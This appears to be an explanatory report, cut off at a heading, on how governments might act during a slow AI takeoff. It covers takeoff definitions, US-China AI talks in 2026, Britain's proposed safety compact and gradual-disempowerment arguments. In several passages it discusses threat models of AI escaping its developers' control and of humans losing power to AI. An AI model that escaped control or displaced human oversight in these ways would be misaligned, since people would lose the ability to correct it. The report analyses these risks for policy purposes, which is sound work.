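# Government behaviour and political change during a slow AI takeoff

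## What is a slow AI takeoff, and why would governments matter in one?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, AI takes years to advance from its current abilities to far beyond human ability, and it visibly changes the world along the way. In a fast takeoff, this happens within days to months, which leaves little time for political reaction. Governments matter more in a slow takeoff because they have time to notice the changes, argue about them and intervene.

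The philosopher Nick Bostrom used these terms differently. In his definitions, collected by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, a "slow" takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a "moderate" one months or years, and a "fast" one minutes to days. Much of what people now call slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. The dispute over takeoff speed predates his definitions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected something gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed.

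### Christiano's test

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable definition of slow takeoff in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise nearly any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, since an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with it.

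Output that doubles in four years at a steady rate grows by about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while doubling in one year requires 100% growth. Even the lower rate is well above the roughly 14% that China's economy grew in 2007, at the height of its boom. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be a very abrupt economic change, slow only in comparison with a fast takeoff.

World economic growth has mostly accelerated gradually. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found candidates only before 3000 BC, when the output figures are largely guesswork.

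Christiano expects the pattern to hold because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still have almost as large an effect. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano allows. Christiano considers the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best counterargument. A modest biological difference separates a species that builds cities from one that does not, so an AI just short of the threshold might be nearly useless. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, whereas developers will optimise their weaker systems for both. The disagreement is mostly about how useful AI will be before it reaches its most powerful form, which also determines the political setting. Christiano expects the most powerful systems to arrive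 in a world already in upheaval, while those who hold the opposing view expect them to arrive in a world that looks much as it did in 2018.

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, technology can progress steadily for years before total output changes noticeably.

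In a worked example from the discussion beneath that post, AI can replace human workers outright, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that rise began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total also roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Tripling is therefore about the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the one-year doubling would come first and the takeoff would count as fast.

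The reply containing this example appears to be by Christiano. The writer had once estimated a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by this test and now estimated 40 to 50%, but almost all of that probability was for scenarios near the boundary between slow and fast. The writer put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%. A takeoff could therefore count as fast by this test and still give governments years of visible progress in which to react.

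### Ability and adoption in 2026

How fast AI gains ability is separate from how fast it changes the world. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes this distinction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides the process into three stages: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society.

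An expert survey cited by Sarma and colleagues suggests how far apart the stages might be. In 2023 the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, until 2116. The dates deserve little weight. Prediction markets already put human-level AI in the 2030s, some heads of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years, and the wording of a question can move survey answers by ten to fifteen years. But 69 years is a large gap for wording to explain, and most of it presumably reflects a belief that firms and institutions change slowly.

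In 2026 the two speeds are far apart. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. METR was also running out of tasks that the newest models failed.

The world economy, meanwhile, looks ordinary. The International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, which ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) called "still sluggish". At that rate output doubles in about 23 years, so Christiano's four-year doubling has not begun. Hou Xintong (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that the fund expected 3.4% for 2027 and 2.3% for the United States in both years. Investment in AI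 and its hardware contributes to this growth by raising demand, but the fund said it remains to be seen whether that investment will also raise productivity.

One reading is that growth will never explode, or not for a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping anyone's control, and argues that people can keep AI under control too without drastic policy interventions. If that is right, governments will spend a long time regulating AI in familiar ways. However, the unremarkable growth figures do not settle the matter, because the substitution example also predicts such figures for the years just before an explosion.

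Governments are used to watching unemployment, output and prices, which lag behind AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials tie their plans to signs of capability instead, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that if the decisive capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, an annual assessment will be too slow to inform decisions.

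### What extra time does to politics

The advantage of a slow takeoff is that a government can respond more than once, while in a fast one it would probably get only one chance. In a slow takeoff, an agency can write a poor rule for weak systems, see it fail and write a better one before strong systems arrive. Officials can also learn from accidents that hurt few people, and can more easily see which companies are pulling ahead and so which to restrain.

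But others can use the same years too. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can earn revenue, hire lobbyists and gain customers who would suffer if a regulator shut down a product. Rival states can build their own AI programmes and cite each other's as a reason not to stop. The public may get used to AI, since each year without a catastrophe makes the people who predicted one look like alarmists.

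Many voters already want more AI regulation than they have. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The same essay reports that 89% of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and 15% think there is enough regulation now. Federal policy in the United States nevertheless moved towards removing barriers for the industry. Answering a poll takes almost no effort, while a company whose business depends on a rule will work on it every day. A slow takeoff would give voters more time to organise, but they might not use it.

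Government interest in AI safety does not rise steadily as the technology improves. Whittlestone writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that it "waxed and waned". The British government hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said his speech was not about AI safety. Models improved throughout those fifteen months. Whittlestone suggests that the reasons may include changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of international competition, all of which could recur during a takeoff lasting several years.

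### Ngo's argument and Pace's doubts

If attention comes and goes, the case for working on policy depends on what happens when it returns. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made that case in 2018 after a public discussion with Ben Pace, of the web forum LessWrong. During the discussion, the two looked for a "double crux", a question whose answer would change both their minds, but didn't find one. Ngo later wrote *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, which describes where they differed.

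Ngo's argument, which assumes a slow takeoff, runs in three steps:

1. AI systems still less generally intelligent than humans cause economic and political shocks, through mass unemployment, large security breaches, more destructive weapons, psychological manipulation or something nobody foresaw.
2. Governments panic.
3. Advisers on AI policy gain real influence, and the world is better off if those advisers are competent and have already spent years working out what to recommend.

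This argument rests on the view that governments can have very large effects because of their scale and their power to coerce. Ngo credits them with driving the eradication of smallpox and the development of space technology and the internet. The third step draws on the economist Milton Friedman's view that a crisis brings change, and that the kind of change depends on the ideas already in circulation.

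The first step depends less on Christiano's test than it might seem to, because mass unemployment is the only one of Ngo's four shocks that needs AI to spread through the economy. A break-in, a weapon or a manipulation campaign needs one capable system and one person willing to use it, and could come in a year of 3% economic growth. Ngo's timing now looks less accurate than that first step. He imagined the shocks arriving "in a few decades", with advisers using the interval for research, but if they arrive in the 2020s, the advisers will have had only a few years to do it.

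The second step of the argument uses three terms. A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. A warning shot is an AI incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited damage itself. A policy window is a short period in which a policy that was politically out of reach can pass. None of these guarantees the next. Officials may notice a warning shot and draw the wrong lesson from it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes roughly this complaint. According to the essay, Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers who were still worrying about the wrong risks.

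Pace doubted that policy was a good use of talented people. Pace argued that since the industrial revolution, the influence of small groups has become heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme successes account for most of the total, as with wealth. Pace concluded that people who want to do good should learn to pursue high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously. In Pace's view, AI policy offers neither big wins nor training in how to look for them.

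Ngo accepted part of the first claim but distinguished success from impact. Without Facebook, MySpace would have become the leading social network, so the founders' enormous success changed less than it seems. Ngo used the third claim to argue the opposite of Pace's conclusion, since a new law can itself be one of the rare extreme successes that Pace was looking for.

Pace's side deserves some allowance because Ngo wrote the account and admitted that it gives more words to Ngo's own arguments. Pace endorsed the wording of the disagreements as broadly accurate, but claimed no expertise and said he had spent at most 30 hours thinking about policy as a career.

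Ngo and Pace disagreed more deeply about what stands in the way of safe AI. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that most solutions would still need careful oversight, and that the odds of getting it were perhaps even. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement it well if one were found. Pace also gave less weight to a slow takeoff. Pace's doubt about a technical solution can survive even if all three of Ngo's steps hold, because an adviser with a minister's full attention but no workable remedy has little to offer. Ngo conceded that the movement did not yet know which interventions to recommend, and saw that as a reason to do more policy research.

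Another premise has weakened since 2018. Ngo did not think popular support was crucial, because specialists could "pull the rope sideways" by seeking targeted changes that neither political side was resisting. That works best on a subject few people care about. In a slow takeoff, voters and lobbies come to care about AI and parties take positions on it, so fewer changes go unopposed.

The rest of this report tests whether weaker AI causes the shocks, whether governments respond to them with large changes, and whether prepared people then shape the result.

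### Which government?

A government is a collection of bodies that have different powers and act at different speeds, which claims like "governments will panic" overlook. The executive (a president, or a cabinet and its ministries) can issue an order within days, but only within the authority that existing law provides. A legislature can create new authority and spend money, but usually takes months or years. Agencies turn statutes into detailed rules. In the United States, they normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments first, which often takes more than a year. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, but they can then suspend a policy within days and spend years deciding whether it was lawful. States and provinces can pass laws on their own schedules and may act where the national government has not.

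These delays matter more when the technology moves quickly. If METR's doubling time held, the length of the tasks that AI could complete would grow almost fiftyfold over the two years of a US Congress, so a bill drafted at the start would have been written for much less capable AI than existed by the end.

Government bodies also oppose each other, though how much depends on the constitution. In Britain the cabinet normally commands a majority in Parliament, so the executive and legislature tend to act together, but in the United States they often do not. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. AllSides' *When AI turns politics upside down* recounts that President Trump signed an executive order to limit such laws anyway that December. Such an order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state law, so much of its effect depends on the courts.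 An adviser who had persuaded the White House that month would still have needed to persuade Congress, the courts and state governments.

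## Would governments slow advanced AI down or race to build it?

Governments have reasons both to slow advanced AI down and to race to build it. It could strengthen an army and raise economic growth, but it could also put voters out of work or escape its developers' control. Different parts of one government can act on different reasons at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and three days later President Trump discussed shared limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping.

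### What governments want from AI

Military advantage is probably the strongest motive for speed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, describes the United States and China as competing for an AI so capable that no rival could match its owner. An official who sees the competition this way will think it dangerous to slow down, because the rival may carry on. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, reportedly called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

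The prospect of growth and tax revenue also gives governments a reason to move quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues report that forecasters expected Chinese AI investment to grow by 48% to $98 billion in 2025, while private AI investment in the United States had reached about $110 billion. Countries without a frontier developer worry about losing access to foreign AI, which makes them reluctant to impose strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the European Union's recent shift from safety towards "competitiveness" partly to such worries.

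The wish for re-election can lead politicians to slow AI down or to speed it up. Most Americans want AI rules even if they slow development, according to the Gallup poll in the previous section. But a politician can take credit for a new data centre this year, while the job losses or accidents that faster development might cause could come after the next election.

Public safety motivates officials more when they have to answer for a particular harm. In November 2026, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences.

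Officials also want authority and money for their agencies. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that heads of government bureaus try to enlarge their budgets because their pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with the budget. A defence ministry that calls AI a weapon is making a case for its own funding, as is a safety institute that calls AI a hazard, though both may also be right. This motive favours more government involvement and makes officials reluctant to give up powers they have gained, but it does not reliably favour either racing or restraint.

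### The levers a state can use

A state can influence AI companies in several capacities, each of which gives it a different kind of lever.

| Role | Lever | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal duties, with fines or bans for breaking them | The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks |
| Customer | Contract terms and the threat to buy elsewhere | In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each |
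| Funder | Money or computing power, with conditions | Britain's budget in late 2026 put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services |
| Security authority | Export licences, secrecy rules and vetting of staff | The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but nothing more advanced |
| Part-owner | Shareholder votes, and sometimes a board seat or a veto | In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel |
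| Treaty partner | Limits on a rival in return for limits at home | In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

Defence ministries can change their contracts and export authorities can change their licensing rules under powers they already have. New laws take much longer, so governments will probably use these executive powers first, even where a law would suit the problem better.

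Some of the government's leverage over companies is weaker than it looks. The four Pentagon contracts were worth at most $800 million together, less than 1% of the private investment figure above, so a company could afford to lose one. The threat would be more serious if the company also stood to lose its security clearances or its other government customers. The Intel stake gave the government a share of the company's profits but little control over its decisions, because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

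The roles can also conflict. A government that owns part of an AI company, or relies on its models for defence, loses something when it restricts that company.

### Four predictions

The best-known prediction of a race is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner's argument has roughly four steps:

1. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and progress would then speed up sharply.
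2. Officials will realise that the resulting systems could decide a war.
3. Start-ups cannot protect such systems from Chinese spies, and nobody will want a private company to command them.
4. The US government will therefore have some form of project of its own by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working in a secure facility.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously and thinks the remedy is a large lead. A country two years ahead can spend several months making its systems safe, which a two-month lead doesn't allow. One objection is that the leader might not choose to use its lead this way, and that a rival who learns of the project will try to close the gap.

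American policy has partly matched this prediction. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has kept tightening chip controls, but it has not taken over the laboratories. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that the laboratories signed a voluntary self-policing accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

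A less dramatic possibility is soft nationalisation, in which the state gains increasing control over AI companies through contracts, security rules and oversight, while private shareholders keep ownership. Full nationalisation would transfer ownership to the state, creating a single chain of command, ending the race between domestic companies and allowing military-grade security. It would also be slow, expensive and legally risky. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. AI researchers could also resign, taking much of a laboratory's value with them.

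Another objection to full nationalisation is that it would leave nobody outside the project to check it. The same executive branch would build the technology, command it and judge whether it was safe. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, warns that a hasty takeover on security grounds could entrench concentrated power. Soft nationalisation carries a milder version of this risk, but it leaves rival companies and outside shareholders in place.

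The Pentagon contracts and the chip licences fit the prediction of soft nationalisation, but so would almost any contact between a government and an AI company, which makes the prediction too easy to confirm. A better test is whether officials can stop a company from training or releasing a model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government should have this authority, and argued that only a legal mandate would ensure that every company complied. American law therefore did not yet give officials this power, at least in that general form.

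A third prediction is that public anger will produce restrictive rules. Opposition slowed nuclear power in many countries and genetically modified crops in Europe, though few opponents feared human extinction. A coalition against AI could unite people worried about jobs, children, fraud and privacy. Leicht warns that job losses could lead to radical policies, including crackdowns on AI, because AI that can replace remote workers would hurt young, wealthy and politically influential people across many regions and countries. A coalition this broad might care more about how companies use AI than about what they build. A ban on AI in hiring or classrooms would reduce the industry's revenue but would not stop laboratories from training more powerful models.

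The polls fit this prediction better than federal law does. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". They also quote the main objection from the president's side, made by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to include fixed costs that they can afford but start-ups cannot. This objection could divide an anti-AI coalition, since many people who distrust AI also distrust the companies asking for the rules.

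The last prediction is negotiated restraint between great powers, and its chances depend on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If each government expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to escape anyone's control, it would most like both sides to hold back, but would rather race than be the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and restraint can last as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it. If each government instead expects to control superintelligence, it would prefer to race even if the other stopped, because the winner would dominate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise is worthless without inspection and penalties.

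Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that the obstacles to an enforceable agreement are severe. They think the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate the industry at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Talks later that year did not overcome either obstacle, because the two governments did not agree to any inspections.

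### Could taking AI seriously make a government more dangerous?

A government that only partly understands advanced AI could be worse for safety than one that hasn't noticed its importance. Officials may learn that AI could bring decisive power, and start racing to build it, before they understand that they could lose control of it. The greater government awareness that people worried about AI often want could therefore reduce safety before improving it. The case for this depends on three ways in which a country might come to slow AI down.

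First, ordinary worries such as unemployment and fraud lead to rules that happen to slow the industry. This can work while officials still see AI as one issue among many. It becomes much harder once they treat AI as a matter of national security, a shift called securitisation, because the executive then makes the decisions in secret. Voters' concerns about their jobs then compete with the claim that the country's survival is at stake.

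The second way is through fear of AI itself. A frightening demonstration or accident could persuade leaders that superintelligence threatens everyone, and make an international treaty seem reasonable. Securitisation hinders this too if officials focus on the wrong threat. After an AI-assisted attack by a foreign group, for instance, they might conclude that their own country needs stronger AI.

Third, governments might slow down for national security reasons. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, that is a reason not to race as well as a reason to race. A race would invite war with rivals who fear being too late, and the winner may lose control of the superintelligence or see it used against democracy at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr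 Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project close to achieving dominance.

Governments may be more likely to race when they are partly aware of what advanced AI could do than when they are unaware of it or fully understand its dangers. At that middle stage, only deterrence by sabotage could still slow development, and it is fragile. It fails if a state can hide its data centres or put them under a mountain, and a government that suspects its rival of doing so will want to build faster. If this pattern holds, whether to alert a government depends on how likely it is to reach a full understanding of the dangers, and on whether the world would have been safe enough had it remained unaware.

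Nuclear history offers some support for the idea. Fear of a German bomb started the American programme, but Germany had largely abandoned a serious attempt to build one by 1942, and the Americans carried on after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Both governments understood that the weapons were terrible, but they failed to agree on the order of the steps. The Americans wanted inspections to work before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

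Britain is a counterexample. It set up a government institute to test frontier AI in 2023, before it had any state project to win a race, and by late 2026 its prime minister was calling for global limits. One explanation is that Britain could not expect to win, and a country in that position may notice the risk first. If so, the valley may exist mainly for the United States and China.

"Awareness" also combines several beliefs that can change separately. A leader may think superintelligence is close without expecting it to win wars, or may fear both China and the technology. The Trump administration in autumn 2026 is hard to place at one point on the scale because it tightened chip controls, spoke of winning and opened talks with China about AI risks.

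Leicht sees the danger in the years between the arrival of AI that does most human work and that of superintelligence. By then, mass job losses may have produced angry, unstable politics, and countries without access to the best AI may fear falling behind for good and consider attacking first. Officials would face constant warnings with no good way to tell which ones mattered. They would be willing to take drastic measures, some of which would be disastrous.

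Leicht recommends preparing for AI's effects on the labour market, widening other countries' access to AI and making governments more competent. Leicht argues that detailed policy for superintelligence should wait, because nobody yet knows enough about the systems and such proposals will only become politically viable after human-level AI has spread. This approach depends on several years passing between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI begins to do most AI research, the gap could become too short for governments to benefit from their improved competence.

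### Would leaders hold back to save themselves?

If superintelligence could kill everyone, it could also kill presidents and their families. A leader therefore doesn't need to be altruistic, or to trust a rival, to want to avoid building it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has made the related argument that the risk is fairly high, but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

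*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this. It describes frequent meetings with policymakers who assume that the companies have AI under control, and with people in the industry who assume that regulation will take care of it, so each group can carry on while waiting for the other to act. Leaders also can't act to save themselves from a danger they don't believe in, and the page cites an unnamed policy adviser who found, as of June 2025, that most members of Congress did not believe the companies were really working on superintelligence.

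Supporters of the self-preservation argument can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both resisted advisers who wanted to escalate, and struck a deal. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced agreements on nuclear risks despite their disagreements over Ukraine, Iran and trade.

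But these leaders kept building nuclear weapons even as they held back from using them. The American arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. People could survive this buildup because a warhead in storage normally does nothing. With superintelligence, building the system may itself be fatal, so the same kind of restraint could come too late. Avoiding nuclear war also took a good deal of luck. Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even.

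Uncertainty weakens the argument further. A leader who ordered a nuclear attack on a nuclear power could be nearly sure of retaliation, whereas experts disagree widely about the danger from AI. Suppose a president believes that an American superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one a 10% chance, and that China will build one whatever happens. A president who cared only about staying alive would then race. The fear of death leads to restraint only if the leader believes that the rival can also be stopped.

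### What did the United States and China agree in 2026?

The U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

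After the summit, the two governments published almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The American wording therefore doesn't mean that the two presidents had agreed to regulate superintelligence in the usual sense.

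Journalists compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so modest communication can come just before real limits. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. AI incidents may be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because a model that behaves strangely in a laboratory may look like a software fault or a company secret. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued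 the working groups.

In November, Bessent announced that the new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining the term.

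Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or that an officer presses a button after a machine has made every choice.

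None of this legally binds either country. The written commitments from September are to exchange views and open a channel, and neither limits the models a country may train. Either president could abandon them without a vote in any legislature. They are still progress from the deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues described in March, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and competition for AI supremacy. If he is right, the agreement covers how the two countries may use AI in war but does not restrict the race to build it.

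### Britain's call for a global pact

Leaders of other countries asked for more at the United Nations in September, calling for the superintelligence race to slow down. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Aguirre wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

On 30 November, Burnham made a fuller proposal to a committee of the British Parliament. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and called for international agreement on four guardrails:

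- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that year, and the British government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of London-based Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call.

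So far the compact is only an aspiration. The G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks a promise, so the United States or China could block a strong agreement or ignore a weak one. China's objection to inspection also applies to the third guardrail. Britain could pass laws for AI developers on its territory, but under the announcement companies are only asked to be transparent and to work with the institute.

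The first guardrail is the most demanding and the least clear. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The proposal does not specify whether Britain wants the compact to require such proof before training, which would stop the most advanced projects, or only to require that developers try their best, which would change very little.

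Burnham will chair the new cabinet committee on AI, which must both pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its dangers. But Britain's priorities have shifted. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues said its government had pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

### What happens when a state needs its citizens less?

The motives discussed so far apply to governments that depend on their citizens. Citizens pay taxes, staff the civil service and serve in the army, and they can threaten to stop. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If AI did most of the work, companies and their machines would produce the income instead, and a government could finance itself by taxing a few firms.

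Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies as AI replaces them, even if no AI rebels. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, the pressure to serve those interests weakens. Each replacement may make sense for the organisation that makes it, and a country that refuses to replace people may fall behind one that does.

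Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), after the "resource curse" of some oil-rich states. A ruler with oil revenue has less need to educate people or bargain with them over taxes. Revenue from AI might have the same effect, and automated security forces would strengthen it, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, some units refused to act against the protesters, and the coup collapsed within days.

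Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how government itself could decay. In this scenario, officials keep moving money and experts from prevention to the most visible crisis, until nobody is left who can question the AI's recommendations. Elections continue, but officials only approve decisions that machines have already made. In Sahoo's simulations, the decay becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. The simulations show what follows from the assumed feedback loops, but they are weak evidence of how real institutions would behave. Sahoo proposes giving preventive agencies constitutionally protected budgets that cannot be diverted to crises.

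One objection is that people can have political power without economic power. Pensioners no longer work for their income, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners are protected by their votes, but they also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet experienced a time when hardly anyone works. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. Political scientists also dispute the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. This evidence suggests that institutions built before the money arrives matter a great deal.

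Governments would probably be slow to shift from workers to AI as their main source of revenue, because they still get most of it from taxes on wages and would notice a collapse in employment long before they could do without workers. But the shift would make AI harder to slow, because public anger is most effective while strikes and lost tax revenue can still hurt a government. A state that drew most of its income from AI would have less to fear from its workers and would lose more revenue by restricting AI companies.

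## How have governments acted as AI grew stronger in 2025 and 2026?

In December 2025 the US government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Six months later it used export law against one company, which then withdrew its two most capable models from all customers worldwide. Congress had passed no new law to authorise either step. The European Union, China and Britain changed their policies less sharply, and not all in the same direction.

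| Date | Step by the US executive | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | The president's general authority over federal agencies |
| February 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two separate statutes on government suppliers |
| 2 June 2026 | Order for a voluntary review of new models | The president's general authority, with no particular statute named |
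| 12 June 2026 | Directive restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations |
| August 2026 | Unpublished framework for the voluntary review | The order of 2 June |

### The order against state AI laws

According to the law firm DWT (2025), Trump intended his December order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to help the United States win the AI race by overriding or penalising burdensome state rules. The Justice Department was to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list the "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* predicted that the administration would target the most comprehensive laws, those of Colorado and California.

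States acted on AI safety before the president did. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December the White House still treated such rules mainly as harmful to American competitiveness.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

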